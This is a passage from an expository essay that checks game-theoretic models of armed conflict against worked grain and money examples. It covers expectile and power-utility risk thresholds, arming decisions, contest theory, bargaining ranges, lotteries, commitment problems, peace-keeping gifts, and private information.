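|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 6.0 | 0.79 |
| War destroys nothing | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 64 percent of contested grain survives, not 40 | 7.2 | 0.68 |
| 50 percent of secure grain and 25 percent of contested grain survive | 3.8 | 0.93 |
| 70 percent of grain is secure, not 50 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| Chance of winning is 20 percent, not 10 | 8.0 | 0.63 |
| Chance of winning is 5 percent, not 10 | 5.0 | 0.89 |

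The "destroys nothing" row reflects a real difference between the models. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that an unarmed war destroys nothing, so even the slightest preference for risk is enough to cause an attack. Tembine includes the destruction, which accounts for the entire difference between 0.50 and 0.79.

Making more grain secure raises the threshold, even though it also raises the average result of war from 6.0 to 6.8 units. The poor side loses less if it is beaten but gains much less if it wins, and an actor who likes risk cares more about the smaller gain.

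The chance of winning matters a great deal, but outsiders are less likely to know it than any other number in the calculation. In a follow-up paper, *Mitigating Polycentric Conflict-Trap Risk in Mali via Intergenerational Volterra Mean-Field-Type Games*, Tembine (2026) derives how an expectile changes when the probabilities shift slightly. By this formula, one more percentage point of winning chance in the grain example is worth 0.2 units to a risk-neutral side but nearly 0.5 units to a side at its attack threshold. If the poor side is already close to attacking, a rumor that the rich side's guards have left could therefore start a war.

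### The same war with a curved utility function

The curved utility functions from the money example can also describe the poor side's attitude to risk. Let the utility of x units be x raised to the power ρ (rho), so that a ρ above 1 is risk-seeking. The poor side attacks when

0.1 × 24^ρ + 0.9 × 4^ρ > 10^ρ.

At ρ = 2 the left-hand side is 72 and the right-hand side is 100, so the actor with squared utility, who went to war over Fearon's $100, does not attack over grain. At ρ = 3 the left-hand side is 1,440 and the right-hand side is 1,000, so the poor side attacks. The threshold is about ρ = 2.5. The rich side again has no threshold, because 56 units are worth less than 90 to anyone who prefers more grain to less.

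A ρ of 2.5 and an α of 0.79 are hard to compare directly, so the last two columns put them on one scale. These columns show the lowest chance of $100 that an actor at the threshold, starting with no other money, would accept over a sure $50. A lower chance means a stronger taste for risk. These figures are also calculations in the model.

| Poor side's endowment | α* | ρ* | Lowest chance accepted, expectile | Lowest chance accepted, power utility |
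|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 18.7 | 5% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 4.8 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 21% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 25% | 37% |

The two methods give roughly the same result for the side with 10 units. It attacks only if it likes risk so much that it would trade a sure $50 for about a one-in-five chance of $100. In both methods, poorer sides need less taste for risk to attack.

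The power function and the expectile give different results in extreme cases. For a side with 30 units, the power function requires an appetite for risk that probably no one has, while the expectile requires a very strong one. As a side's units approach zero, the expectile threshold stops falling at 0.75, but the power threshold keeps falling toward 1, which is risk neutrality. It falls slowly, and a side with a tenth of a unit still needs a ρ of about 1.2.

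This happens because large prizes count differently under the two methods. If the chance of winning halves and the prize doubles, the expectile of a long shot hardly changes, because twice the grain is worth twice as much. Under squared utility, twice the grain is worth four times as much, so the same change doubles the expected utility of the prize. The floor under the threshold therefore results from choosing the expectile, not from the nature of war, and a forecaster who uses the floor to rule out attacks by mildly risk-seeking but desperate groups is relying on that choice.

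The expectile and power utility also differ in how they treat wealth that the war cannot touch. Suppose the poor side has another 20 units safely hidden. It then compares 30 units in peace with 44 or 24 in war. As Bellini and colleagues note, adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises an expectile by exactly that amount, so the threshold stays at 0.79. Under power utility, the threshold roughly doubles, from about 2.5 to 5.1, because the possible gains and losses are now small compared with what the side owns. A forecaster therefore has to know the side's total wealth to use the power function, but only what is at stake to use the expectile.

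Small bets can show which description fits a real actor better. Suppose two sides each have 10 units, are exactly at their attack thresholds, and are offered a bet that would win or lose them one unit. The side with power utility wants at least a 46 percent chance of winning, so it is almost risk-neutral over small stakes. The side described by the expectile accepts a 21 percent chance, because its attitude to risk is the same at all stakes. If the expectile is the right description, a group willing to start a war at odds of nine to one against should also accept very unfavorable bets in everyday dealings. A group that takes such risks in war but bargains carefully over the price of fuel fits the power function better, or perhaps does not like risk at all.

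## Checking the prediction when the sides can arm

The attack threshold of 0.79 applies to a side that goes to war unarmed, because in Tembine's Theorem 14 the attacker declares war and sets its arms to zero.

The poor side seems to have no reason to attack unarmed, however much it likes risk. In the same game it could buy a few weapons first and be sure of almost 24 units, as in the surprise attack. An unarmed attacker gets 24 only if it wins against odds of nine to one.

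It doesn't help if weapons come only in large lots. A poor side that had to spend all 10 of its units to field any force would still take 18 units from an unarmed rival.

### Why risk attitude drops out

In Tembine's Theorem 7, the attacker has these few weapons, and the condition for unarmed peace is the same as in Garfinkel and Syropoulos. The condition does not depend on α (Corollary 4), because an attacker who is certain to win faces no risk. This conflicts with Theorem 14, where the outcome depends on α.

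The conflict is complete, as a little algebra shows. Theorem 14 requires that winning leave the attacker better off than peace:

βσRi + βγ(1 − σ)R > Ri.

Moving the first term to the other side gives

βγ(1 − σ)R > (1 − βσ)Ri.

Unarmed peace requires, for the same side,

(1 − βσ)Ri ≥ βγ(1 − σ)R.

The last two lines are negations of each other. Whenever Theorem 14 gives a threshold for a side, that side already has a reason to leave unarmed peace, whatever its α. If unarmed peace holds, even victory would leave a side no better off than peace, so no attitude to risk could lead it to start a war. Once the attacker can buy a few weapons, there is no endowment at which α* separates the groups that attack an unarmed rival from those that don't.

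Tembine remarks after Theorem 16 that risk sensitivity changes how much sides arm for war but not the conditions for peace. That is right for this model, but it weakens the explanation of the Sahel attacks as the work of extreme risk-seekers, because a risk-averse group with 10 units would also attack an unarmed rival in the model.

Corollary 4 has its own weak point, because it relies on even a barely armed attacker being certain to beat an unarmed rival. Under Hirshleifer's rule, where the odds depend on the difference in arms, that attacker has only an even chance. The poor side would then end up with 24 units or 4, against 10 in peace, and its attack threshold would be 0.30, so only a fairly risk-averse side would keep the peace. Risk attitude matters again under this rule, but a poor side's decision to keep the peace now needs explaining, rather than its decision to attack.

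### A rival that already has guns

The groups that Tembine wants to explain fight armies and foreign forces, which are armed. This check therefore assumes that the rich side already holds 8.3 guns (units of arms), the amount it would buy for an open war, and has paid for them out of its 90 units. The poor side can see this and may buy its own guns before attacking. Tembine does not report the following calculation, which uses the model with the grain example's values.

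If the poor side buys g guns, its chance of winning is g/(g + 8.3). An expectile multiplies the odds of winning by α/(1 − α), so the attack is worth

0.4(10 − g) + 0.2(91.7 − g) × αg / [αg + (1 − α)8.3].

The first term is the poor side's surviving secure grain. The second is the surviving pool multiplied by the weight the poor side puts on winning it. For each α, the side picks the g that maximizes the total. A risk-neutral side buys 8.3 guns and values the war at 9.0 units, so it stays at peace and keeps its 10. The value reaches 10 at an α of about 0.56, where the side buys 8.1 guns. It would then win 49 percent of the time and have 17.5 units after a victory or 0.8 after a defeat.

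An α of 0.56 is a much milder taste for risk than 0.79. An actor at 0.56 would give up a sure $50 for a 44 percent chance of $100, while one at 0.79 would do so for a 21 percent chance. The power utility function gives nearly the same answer, with a threshold of about ρ = 1.2 instead of 2.5. The threshold drops, even though the rival now has guns, because the poor side can raise its chance of winning from one in ten to one in two by arming.

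The number of guns the rich side holds matters a great deal.

| Rich side's guns | Attack threshold α* | Guns the poor side buys | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 8.8 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 68% |
| 6.8 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 55% |
| 8.3 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 49% |
| 15 | 0.73 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 16% |

The last two columns describe a side exactly at its threshold. As the rich side's guns approach zero, so does the threshold, as in Corollary 4. If the rich side has fewer than about 6.8 guns, even a risk-neutral neighbor will attack. Above that number, only risk-seekers attack, and the more guns the rich side has, the more risk-seeking they must be. Before attributing an attack to risk-seeking, a forecaster should therefore check that the target was well armed.

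### Do sides that like risk buy more arms?

Tembine's paper is inconsistent about whether less cautious sides arm more, which matters because an analyst might read a build-up as a sign of recklessness. Theorem 12 states that, among risk-averse sides, the less cautious ones buy more arms in total. The comment that follows says instead that cautious populations overinvest in arms to protect themselves. The proof supports the comment rather than the theorem, but only because it mistakenly treats an expression as negative after arguing that it is positive. Theorem 13 and Corollary 8 then return to the claim that risk-averse sides arm less than risk-neutral ones.

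A closed formula later in the paper settles the matter for identical sides. For two sides and the grain example's values, it reduces to

guns per side = 100α(1 − α) / (2 + 3α − 2α²).

| α | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns per side | 3.9 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Arming rises with α up to about 0.45 and then falls. Theorem 13 therefore fails between 0.45 and 0.5, where a little more caution means slightly more guns. The comment about cautious populations fails below 0.45, and Corollary 8 fails between 0.4 and 0.5. These errors are small, since 8.4 guns is hardly more than 8.3. The large effect is that very timid and very reckless sides both buy few arms.

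Nor is the peak an accident of the example. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

σ(1 − 2α) = γ(1 − σ)α².

The right-hand side is positive, so arming always peaks at an α below one half. Moving from risk neutrality toward risk-seeking therefore always reduces arms in a war between two identical sides that both value gambles by expectiles.

Two things discourage a risk-seeker from arming. First, better odds matter less to it. At even odds, a side with an α of 0.7 puts a weight of 0.7 on winning, and each percentage point added to its actual chance of winning raises that weight by only 0.84 points, compared with a full point for a neutral side. Second, every gun shrinks the pool, which matters more to a side that puts more weight on winning it. A cautious side also gains less than a full point from better odds, but the shrinking pool matters less to it because it puts less weight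 on winning.

The formula also works for sides with 10 and 90 units that share the same α, because a side's own endowment does not enter the condition that determines how much it arms. (Tembine's Corollary 9, that poorer sides buy fewer arms, is therefore true only when the poor side runs out of money or differs in some other way.)

Now suppose the poor side has an α of 0.7, the rich side is risk-neutral, and both see the war coming. The poor side buys 7.1 guns and the rich side buys 8.3. The poor side has a 46 percent chance of winning, yet it values the war at 12.4 units and prefers it to peace. A forecaster who expected the side with the bigger build-up to start the war would be wrong in this case.

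### What contest theory had already found

Economists had studied risk attitude in contests for decades before Tembine's paper, mostly with lobbying in mind. In the standard contest, players spend money to raise their chances of winning a fixed prize, and the losers don't get their money back. Skaperdas (1991), in *Conflict and attitudes toward risk*, extended this work to conflict. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that the more timid of two contestants always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, which caps what a loser can lose. Without the cap, the more timid contestant may or may not have the better chance.

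The grain example has a version of this cap. If none of the grain is secure, a loser ends up with nothing however many guns it bought, so buying guns doesn't make defeat any worse and only makes it less likely. Two sides with 50 units each then buy 29 guns at an α of 0.3, 25 at 0.5 and 19 at 0.7. Arming falls steadily as the sides become more willing to take risks, and if they differ, the more cautious one buys more. Whether fear leads to disarmament or to an arms race can therefore depend on how much a defeated side keeps.

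A related distinction explains why general results are scarce. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, separated spending that makes the prize bigger from spending that improves the odds of getting it. Risk aversion always reduces the first kind, since a bigger prize widens the gap between winning and losing. It may raise or lower the second, because spending more on the odds can make the result either more or less certain.

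The effect on the second kind depends largely on what economists call prudence. A prudent actor has a utility function with a positive third derivative, and dislikes spending that cuts into what it will have if things go badly. Before Konrad and Schlesinger wrote, Millner and Pratt had shown that in a contest between two identical players, those who are both risk-averse and prudent spend less than risk-neutral ones. Treich extended the result to more than two players in 2010. Jindapon and Whaley (2015), in *Risk lovers and the rent over-investment puzzle*, analyzed players who like risk. They found that two identical players spend more than risk-neutral ones if and only if they are imprudent, meaning that the third derivative is negative, regardless of whether they like risk.

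For a prize of 1, two risk-neutral players spend 0.25 each. Two players whose utility is the square of their money, like the actor who went to war over Fearon's $100, also spend exactly 0.25 each, because the third derivative of a square is zero. Players with utility e^(3w), where w is wealth, are strongly risk-seeking but prudent, and by Jindapon and Whaley's formula they spend only 0.15 each. Risk-averse players with the mirror-image utility, −e^(−3w), also spend 0.15 each, so spending alone does not reveal whether two players seek or avoid risk. With three or more players, risk-seeking does affect spending, and Jindapon and Whaley show that a large group of risk-lovers can together spend more than the prize is worth.

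Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, show that a contest between risk-averse players can have more than one equilibrium. In their example, ten identical risk-averse players compete for a prize of 1. In one equilibrium, all ten spend 0.056 each. In another, three spend 0.184 each and the other seven spend nothing, and because the players are identical, nothing about them determines which three spend. With risk-neutral players, there is only one equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley had shown in earlier work that multiple equilibria also can't occur under one common type of risk aversion, in which a player's dislike of a given gamble does not change with wealth. With that type, the less risk-averse of two otherwise identical players spends more, and in large contests the most cautious players drop out.

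This work also gives no simple rule for unequal wealth. In *The Power of Money*, Schroyen and Treich (2016) find that a richer contestant finds effort less costly but also values the prize less, and that which effect is stronger depends on the type of contest. They conclude that their theory does not support general claims that inequality spurs conflict.

A side may also choose its attitude to risk, for example by picking the commander or software that will act for it. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, study firms that care only about average profit but can set how cautiously their automated agents bid. In one of their two formats, the all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. This resembles an arms race in which the bigger spender is certain to win, except that the bidders do not know how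 much their rivals value the prize.

With two neutral agents, each firm earns 16.5 on average. If one firm switches to a slightly risk-averse agent, it earns 16.6 and its rival's earnings fall to 16.0. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both with 16.1. The switching continues until both use the most cautious agent on offer and earn 14.2 each. In Bichler and colleagues' own payoff tables, this equilibrium lowers the bidders' payoffs, although they conclude that it raises them. The cautious agents bid very little when the prize is worth little to them and a lot when it is worth a lot. In a first-price auction, where losers pay nothing, the firms choose risk-seeking agents instead. If these incentives carry over to conflict, a cautious commander may indicate that the losing side would suffer heavy losses, rather than that the government is cautious.

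### Contest experiments

Laboratory contests could show whether people who like risk spend more or less. Millner and Pratt ran an early one alongside their theory, and Cornes and Hartley describe its results as consistent with lower spending by risk-averse players.

Schmidt, Shupp and Walker ran a harder test. Their subjects played three contests that are equivalent for a risk-neutral player but usually not for anyone else, so each person's risk attitude should produce a particular pattern across the three. No mix of risk attitudes among the subjects could produce the observed patterns if everyone was playing their best response. A model in which risk attitudes differ and people also make mistakes, less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more, could produce very similar patterns. Risk attitude may well be part of the explanation, but adding error makes a model easier to fit, which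 weakens the evidence for any particular effect of risk attitude on spending.

The most consistent finding is that subjects spend more than the theory predicts for risk-neutral players. Jindapon and Whaley note that most contest experiments find this, and suggest that risk-loving combined with imprudence may explain it. The size of the effect counts against their suggestion, at least for the simplest functions. In their numerical example, players start with 4 units and compete for a prize of 1. If utility is wealth to the power of 1.5, which is risk-seeking and imprudent, their formula for two players gives spending of 0.2503 instead of 0.25. An excess of about a tenth of one percent would be too small to detect in a laboratory. The other explanations they list, including limited reasoning and pleasure in winning, don't have this problem, and pleasure in winning could also cause wars.

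### Why armed peace is hard to keep

The rich side did not have to buy the 8.3 guns that deterred a risk-neutral poor side. If it has to buy its guns and the poor side can see them before deciding, about 6.8 guns deter a risk-neutral poor side and leave the rich side with 83 units, compared with about 41 in an open war. Even 30 guns, enough to deter any poor side with an α below 0.9, would leave it with 60. The rich side's main difficulty is guessing α. If it buys only enough guns to deter a poor side with an α of 0.6 and faces one with an α of 0.8, it will have spent units on guns without preventing the war.

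It is hard for a side to stay armed once its arms seem to have deterred a war. If both sides choose their arms at the same time, a rich side that expects peace has no reason to pay for them. The problem remains even when each side can see the other's arms, as Jackson and Morelli (2007) show in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*. In each period of their model, two risk-neutral countries choose their arms, observe each other's and then decide whether to fight. If they stay at peace, they choose again in the next period. The winner of a war takes part of the loser's future income and never has to arm again.

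Suppose the two countries match each other's arms and never fight. If war is costly enough that neither wants to attack an equal, either country can cut its arms slightly, save the money and still not be worth attacking. The other country can do the same, so the matched level can't last. But if both countries cut far enough, one can suddenly build up its arms, attack and win.

Jackson and Morelli do find a case of permanent peace, but it requires peace and war to be worth exactly the same. Suppose each country has an income of 100 units a period, a victor gains half the loser's income, a war costs each side 9 units, and income is worth 10 percent less for each period it is delayed. Suppose also that a country with at least 26 units of arms always beats one with fewer, and that the odds are otherwise even. Both countries can then hold 26 units of arms and stay at peace, which is worth 740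 units to each over all periods, exactly as much as a war at those levels. If the link between arms and victory were smoother, a slightly higher cost of war would let both countries start trimming their arms again, and a slightly lower cost would make them fight.

If war costs are very high, peace lasts because war is never worthwhile. If they are very low, even equal countries fight, to avoid paying for arms forever. In between, countries have to vary their arms unpredictably, and Jackson and Morelli prove that three levels of arms must appear. "Doves" arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, "hawks" arm heavily and sometimes attack, and "deterrents" arm at a middle level, which is not the best choice against doves but is enough to keep hawks from attacking. Peace may last a very long time, but in every period there is some chance that a hawk meets a dove. The initiator is then the more heavily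 armed side. It has no taste for risk and may have started with no more resources than its victim.

The order of moves also matters. Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with a 1993 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which countries take turns to arm. Each country knows that the other can respond before it can change its own arms again, and the outcome is a lasting stalemate. Peace is harder to keep if arms are hidden, because a country can secretly skimp on the weapons meant to protect it. Meirowitz and Sartori modeled this in 2007.

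Tembine is more hopeful, and suggests that if some groups in the Sahel visibly disarmed, others would want fewer arms too. In the grain example they would, but this does not bring peace. If the rich side cuts its guns from 8.3 to 4, a risk-neutral poor side needs 7.5 guns to attack instead of 8.3, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent. Attacking becomes worth 12.5 units on average, compared with 10 from peace, so the poor side now has a reason to attack that it did not have before.

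## Checking whether a deal could prevent the conflict

A side that would rather fight than keep what it has may still accept a better offer. The comparisons so far are between war and the existing division of resources, so a forecaster also has to check whether some other division would leave both sides better off than fighting. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, and if it is empty, no division can prevent the war.

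### Fearon's theorem

In the money example, two risk-neutral people who fight over $100 each end up with $30 on average. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting. The range of such splits is $40 wide, which equals the total the two would spend on the fight.

Fearon proves a general version for two sides, A and B, that can divide a territory between them. Each side's utility is 0 if it gets none of the territory and 1 if it gets all of it. A wins a war with probability p, the winner takes the whole territory, and fighting reduces the sides' utilities by cA and cB. The expected utility of war is then p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B. If neither side is risk-seeking and cA and cB are both positive, both sides prefer some division to war.

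To see why, give each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

1. A risk-neutral A values the share p at exactly p. A risk-averse A values it at p or more, because a concave curve from 0 to 1 never dips below the straight line between them.
2. War is worth only p − cA to A, so A prefers the share.
3. The same reasoning applies to B, whose share is 1 − p.

For two risk-neutral sides, the shares for A that both prefer to war run from p − cA to p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are each side's costs of war. Risk aversion widens this range. A risk-seeker's utility curve lies below the risk-neutral straight line, so it values a certain share of p less than a chance p of winning everything. Whether it still prefers the share to war depends on how much war costs.

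The theorem also requires that the sides can divide the prize finely. Fearon considers this a mild requirement, since they can add money to the deal or trade one issue against another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

### How much risk-seeking closes the range

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture on game theory, shows the range of deals that both sides would accept closing. Each side's utility is its share raised to the power ρ. The first side wins a war with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, and fighting lowers each side's utility by 0.2. The expected utility of war is therefore 0.2 for the first side and 0.4 for the second. To accept a deal, the first side needs a share of at least 0.2^(1/ρ), and the second needs at least 0.4^(1/ρ).

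| ρ of both sides | Least the first side accepts | Most the second side concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.84 | Very wide |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Wide |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 | Narrow |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | Empty |

By these formulas, the range disappears at a ρ of about 1.77. At that value, each side would give up a sure half of the territory for a 29 percent chance of all of it.

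If only the first side likes risk, the second will concede up to 60 percent of the territory regardless of the first side's ρ, and some deal remains acceptable to both until that ρ reaches about 3.15. That is an extreme preference for risk, strong enough to trade a sure half of the territory for an 11 percent chance of all of it. But the smallest share the first side will accept rises well before then. It is 20 percent if the first side is risk-neutral, 45 percent at a ρ of 2, which is more than its chance of winning the war, and 58 percent at a ρ of 3. A forecaster who learns that one leader likes risk should expect large demands, and perhaps large concessions, before expecting a war.

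The exact cutoffs depend on measuring costs in utility, because a utility loss of 0.2 corresponds to a different amount of territory for each value of ρ. In Fearon's example, costs are in dollars, and two actors whose utility is the square of the money they receive would each insist on at least $50.71 of the $100, so the pot is $1.42 too small. An outsider who added $2 could prevent that war.

### Are such leaders as rare as Fearon thinks?

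Fearon's comparison with a compulsive gambler applies only to leaders who like risk at every level of wealth. He also argues that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. That seems true, but it does not make them risk-averse. An actor with squared utility likes risk and also wants to keep its territory.

A leader may also like risk over only part of the range, and the proof fails even then. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) asked a large national sample of American adults whether they approved of how the president handled a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied how aggressively the foreign leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in war or a settlement, and how much territory each country got.

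Approval was highest at an even split. It rose much more between 30 and 50 percent of the territory than between 0 and 30 percent. A president who wanted only approval would therefore be risk-seeking when offered less than half, and would lose approval by taking more than half. Two equally strong countries with such presidents could easily agree on an even split. The danger of conflict is greater when the sides are unequal, because a share that matches the weaker side's strength is below half, where its leader prefers to gamble.

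Aggressive foreign rhetoric raised approval after a successful war by 18 percentage points and lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half. Gottfried and Trager treat approval as a stand-in for what a leader wants, which is reasonable for a president facing voters but much less so for the commander of an armed group.

Even Hitler, Fearon's possible exception, is a doubtful case. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating a German demand for land in the east. This unwillingness could be explained by an empty bargaining range, or by a range of deals that nobody expected Hitler to keep.

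### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell has a stronger objection to blaming war on a taste for risk, which is that an actor that likes gambling can gamble without going to war. If one side would win a war 40 percent of the time, the two sides could instead draw lots for the territory at the same odds and avoid the losses that fighting causes. In the lecture's example, the lottery is worth 0.4 to the first side and 0.6 to the second, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 from war. These figures hold for any ρ, because the only possible results are everything and nothing.

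The two actors who could not split Fearon's $100 could toss a coin for it. Each starts with $20, so the toss leaves each with either $120 or $20. Its expected utility is 7,400, compared with 5,000 for war and 4,900 for an even split. They much prefer the toss to the split because they like risk.

Powell argues that two risk-seekers might still fight because the loser of the lottery may not accept the result. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a court case only if it is binding. Risk-seeking therefore belongs among what he calls commitment problems, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one of them would later break it.

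In the grain example, suppose the sides with 10 and 90 units draw lots for the insecure half of all the grain, and the poor side has a one-in-ten chance of winning, as in the unarmed war in Tembine's model. The poor side ends up with 55 units if it wins and 5 if it loses, which averages 10, the same as peace. But a poor side with an α of 0.8 values the draw at 20.4 units, twice as much as either peace or war. A risk-neutral rich side still averages 90, so it loses nothing by agreeing.

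Nine times out of ten, though, the poor side loses the draw and has only 5 units. It would then fight rather than accept the result, because a surprise attack would be worth 22 units to it and even an open war would be worth 6.7 on average. The rich side can foresee this, so it has no reason to take part. If the rich side lost the draw, it would keep its word, because it would still have 45 units, which is too much for it to gain from attacking.

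A taste for risk can therefore explain a war only if the sides could not arrange or enforce such a lottery. Fearon cites mafia bosses who reportedly avoided wars among their families by drawing lots for construction contracts. Countries and armed groups often have no one to enforce the draw. Norms may also rule out such arrangements. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over the Spanish throne, but nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates take turns as king. Fearon thinks that would have violated too many norms to work domestically. Powell's argument also assumes that the sides agree on each side's odds of winning a war, since otherwise they may not agree on the odds of the lottery.

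### Promises that a change in power will break

Commitment problems can arise even when neither side likes risk. In Powell's account, their usual cause is a large, rapid shift in each side's chance of winning. A side that is about to become stronger can offer generous terms now, but it will want to renegotiate later, so its rival may prefer to fight while its own odds are still good.

Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ and then stay there. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side attacks when

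Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points for the declining side to fight. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will go from 30 to 60 percent. If the declining side fights now, it wins 70 percent of the time and gets 56 percent of the original prize on average. If it waits, the rising side will demand 48 percent, which is what it would get on average from a war at the new odds. That would leave the declining side with 52 percent, so it fights now. If the rising side's chance went only to 50 percent, waiting would leave the declining side with 60 percent, and it would not fight.

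Fearon complains that the usual account of preventive war ignores concessions. The answer is that the rising side would willingly make them but can't commit to keep making them. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that theories based on this commitment problem don't explain how a war solves it unless the war destroys one side completely, which few wars do. The same doubt applies to the failed lottery, because a side that would not accept losing the draw may not accept losing a war either if it still has an army.

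### Paying the poor side

A gift made in advance can keep the peace without any promise. In the grain example's model of war and peace payoffs, a side with at least a third of the grain has no reason to launch a surprise attack. The rich side can therefore give the poor side 23.3 units, raising it from 10 to 33.3. This leaves the rich side with 66.7 units, compared with an average of 41 after open war. Even a rich side that loves risk would rather make the gift, because the most it could get from any war is 56 units.

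A smaller gift of 14 units would not be enough. It would bring the poor side up to the 24 units that the surprise attack was worth, but the poor side could take the gift and attack anyway, ending up with 29.6. The rich side has to give the other 9.3 units because the poor side cannot commit itself to not attacking after taking the gift.

As with the surprise attack, the poor side's attitude to risk makes no difference here. But if the rich side has time to arm after a declaration of war, that attitude does affect the payment needed to prevent the war. A risk-neutral poor side with 10 units then needs no payment. A poor side with the same 10 units and an α of 0.7, which values open war at 12.4 units, needs a gift of about 4, a small amount for the rich side to give up to avoid a war.

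Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that gifts fail when war is not destructive enough. With the example's other values unchanged, their conditions give three cases:

| Contested grain that survives a war | Can a gift keep the peace? |
|---|---|
| Up to 45 percent | Yes, however unequal the sides are |
| 45 to 60 percent | Yes, unless the poor side has almost nothing |
| More than 60 percent | No |

In the last case, no division satisfies both sides, because each needs more than half the grain. In the middle case, a peaceful division exists, but the rich side may not want to give up enough grain to reach it. For example, if 56 percent of the contested grain survives, the poor side needs 46.7 units to keep the peace. But if the poor side starts with fewer than about 3.2 units, it can buy so few arms that the rich side prefers to fight. More secure property reduces the gift that the poor side needs,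 but it can also make gifts less likely to work, because it increases what the rich side would keep in a war.

The rich side could also destroy some of its own grain so that there is less to steal. *Inequality and conflict* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2020) shows that this can support peace but that a gift is better for both sides. In the grain example, a rich side facing a rival with 10 units would have to burn 70 of its 90 to keep the peace. It wouldn't do this, because the remaining 20 is less than it would average in an open war. With endowments of 20 and 80, it could burn 40 and keep 40, slightly more than the 37 it would get from war, but a gift of 13.3 would leave it with 66.7. Burning might appeal to a rich side that can't safely deliver a gift, but otherwise there seems to be little reason to choose it.

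The right size for a gift is harder to judge when the poor side's strength can change after the offer. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. Both then find out, and either can reject the division and fight. Suppose the sides start out equally strong, the resources total 100 units, and war would destroy 20 of them. An even split guarantees peace only if neither side's chance of winning can rise above 62.5 percent, because 62.5 percent of the remaining 80 units is 50, the same amount each side gets from the split. If both sides' chances can rise higher than that, no division guarantees peace.

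When uncertainty is small, the government in Taylor's model offers enough to prevent war in every case, and it offers more as uncertainty grows. Above a critical level of uncertainty, it stops guaranteeing peace, offers less as uncertainty grows, and accepts a rising chance of war. Both sides are risk-neutral, so a forecaster would be wrong to call the government reckless for taking this chance.

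### What the other side doesn't know

Taylor's two sides have the same information. Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information, where one side knows something about its strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. If both sides in the money example were sure of victory, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 would satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so any disagreement must come from private information. They can't simply tell each other what they know, because each would get a better deal by seeming stronger or more determined than it is.

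In the lecture's example, the first side seizes territory, and the second side either accepts the loss or declares war. Both know that the first side would win a war 40 percent of the time, and war costs the first side 0.2. Only the second side knows its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The first side could safely take 40 percent of the territory, for a payoff of 0.40. It does best by taking 80 percent, which the second side accepts 60 percent of the time and fights over 40 percent of the time. The first side's average payoff is then 0.56. Both sides are risk-neutral in this example, yet they often go to war at the same odds of winning that required a ρ of 3.15 to close the range.

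Private information also changes the effect of risk attitude. *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war* (Tarar 2022) shows that when a side making an offer is unsure whether its rival will accept, even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely. The offer is then a gamble, in addition to war. The next table applies this idea to the lecture's example by giving the first side a utility of x^ρ.

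| First side's ρ | Share it takes | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 52% |

Every row has a division that both sides would prefer to war. A less cautious side causes more wars even if it is still risk-averse, and no threshold separates peaceful types from warlike ones here. This pattern is probably a better guide to real crises than a single cutoff, because governments rarely know exactly what their opponents would accept. Tarar also finds that uncertainty about the opponent's attitude to risk can cause war by itself. A rich side faces this uncertainty when it has to guess how large a gift its neighbor needs.

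A standoff can become less dangerous when each side learns more about its own stakes. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a standoff in which each side chooses how long to hold out while the risk of disaster grows. Conceding safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and outlasting the rival adds a benefit that each side can only estimate. If the two sides' estimates are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the chance of disaster is about 16 percent under the paper's formula. If both sides learn to judge their own stakes better, so that their estimates range from 0 to 1 with the same average, the chance falls to about 13 percent. It falls because sides that learn they have little to gain give up sooner, and the standoff ends as soon as one side gives up. If the stakes then double, so that the estimates range from 0 to 2, the chance rises to about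 21 percent.

### Challenges by cautious sides

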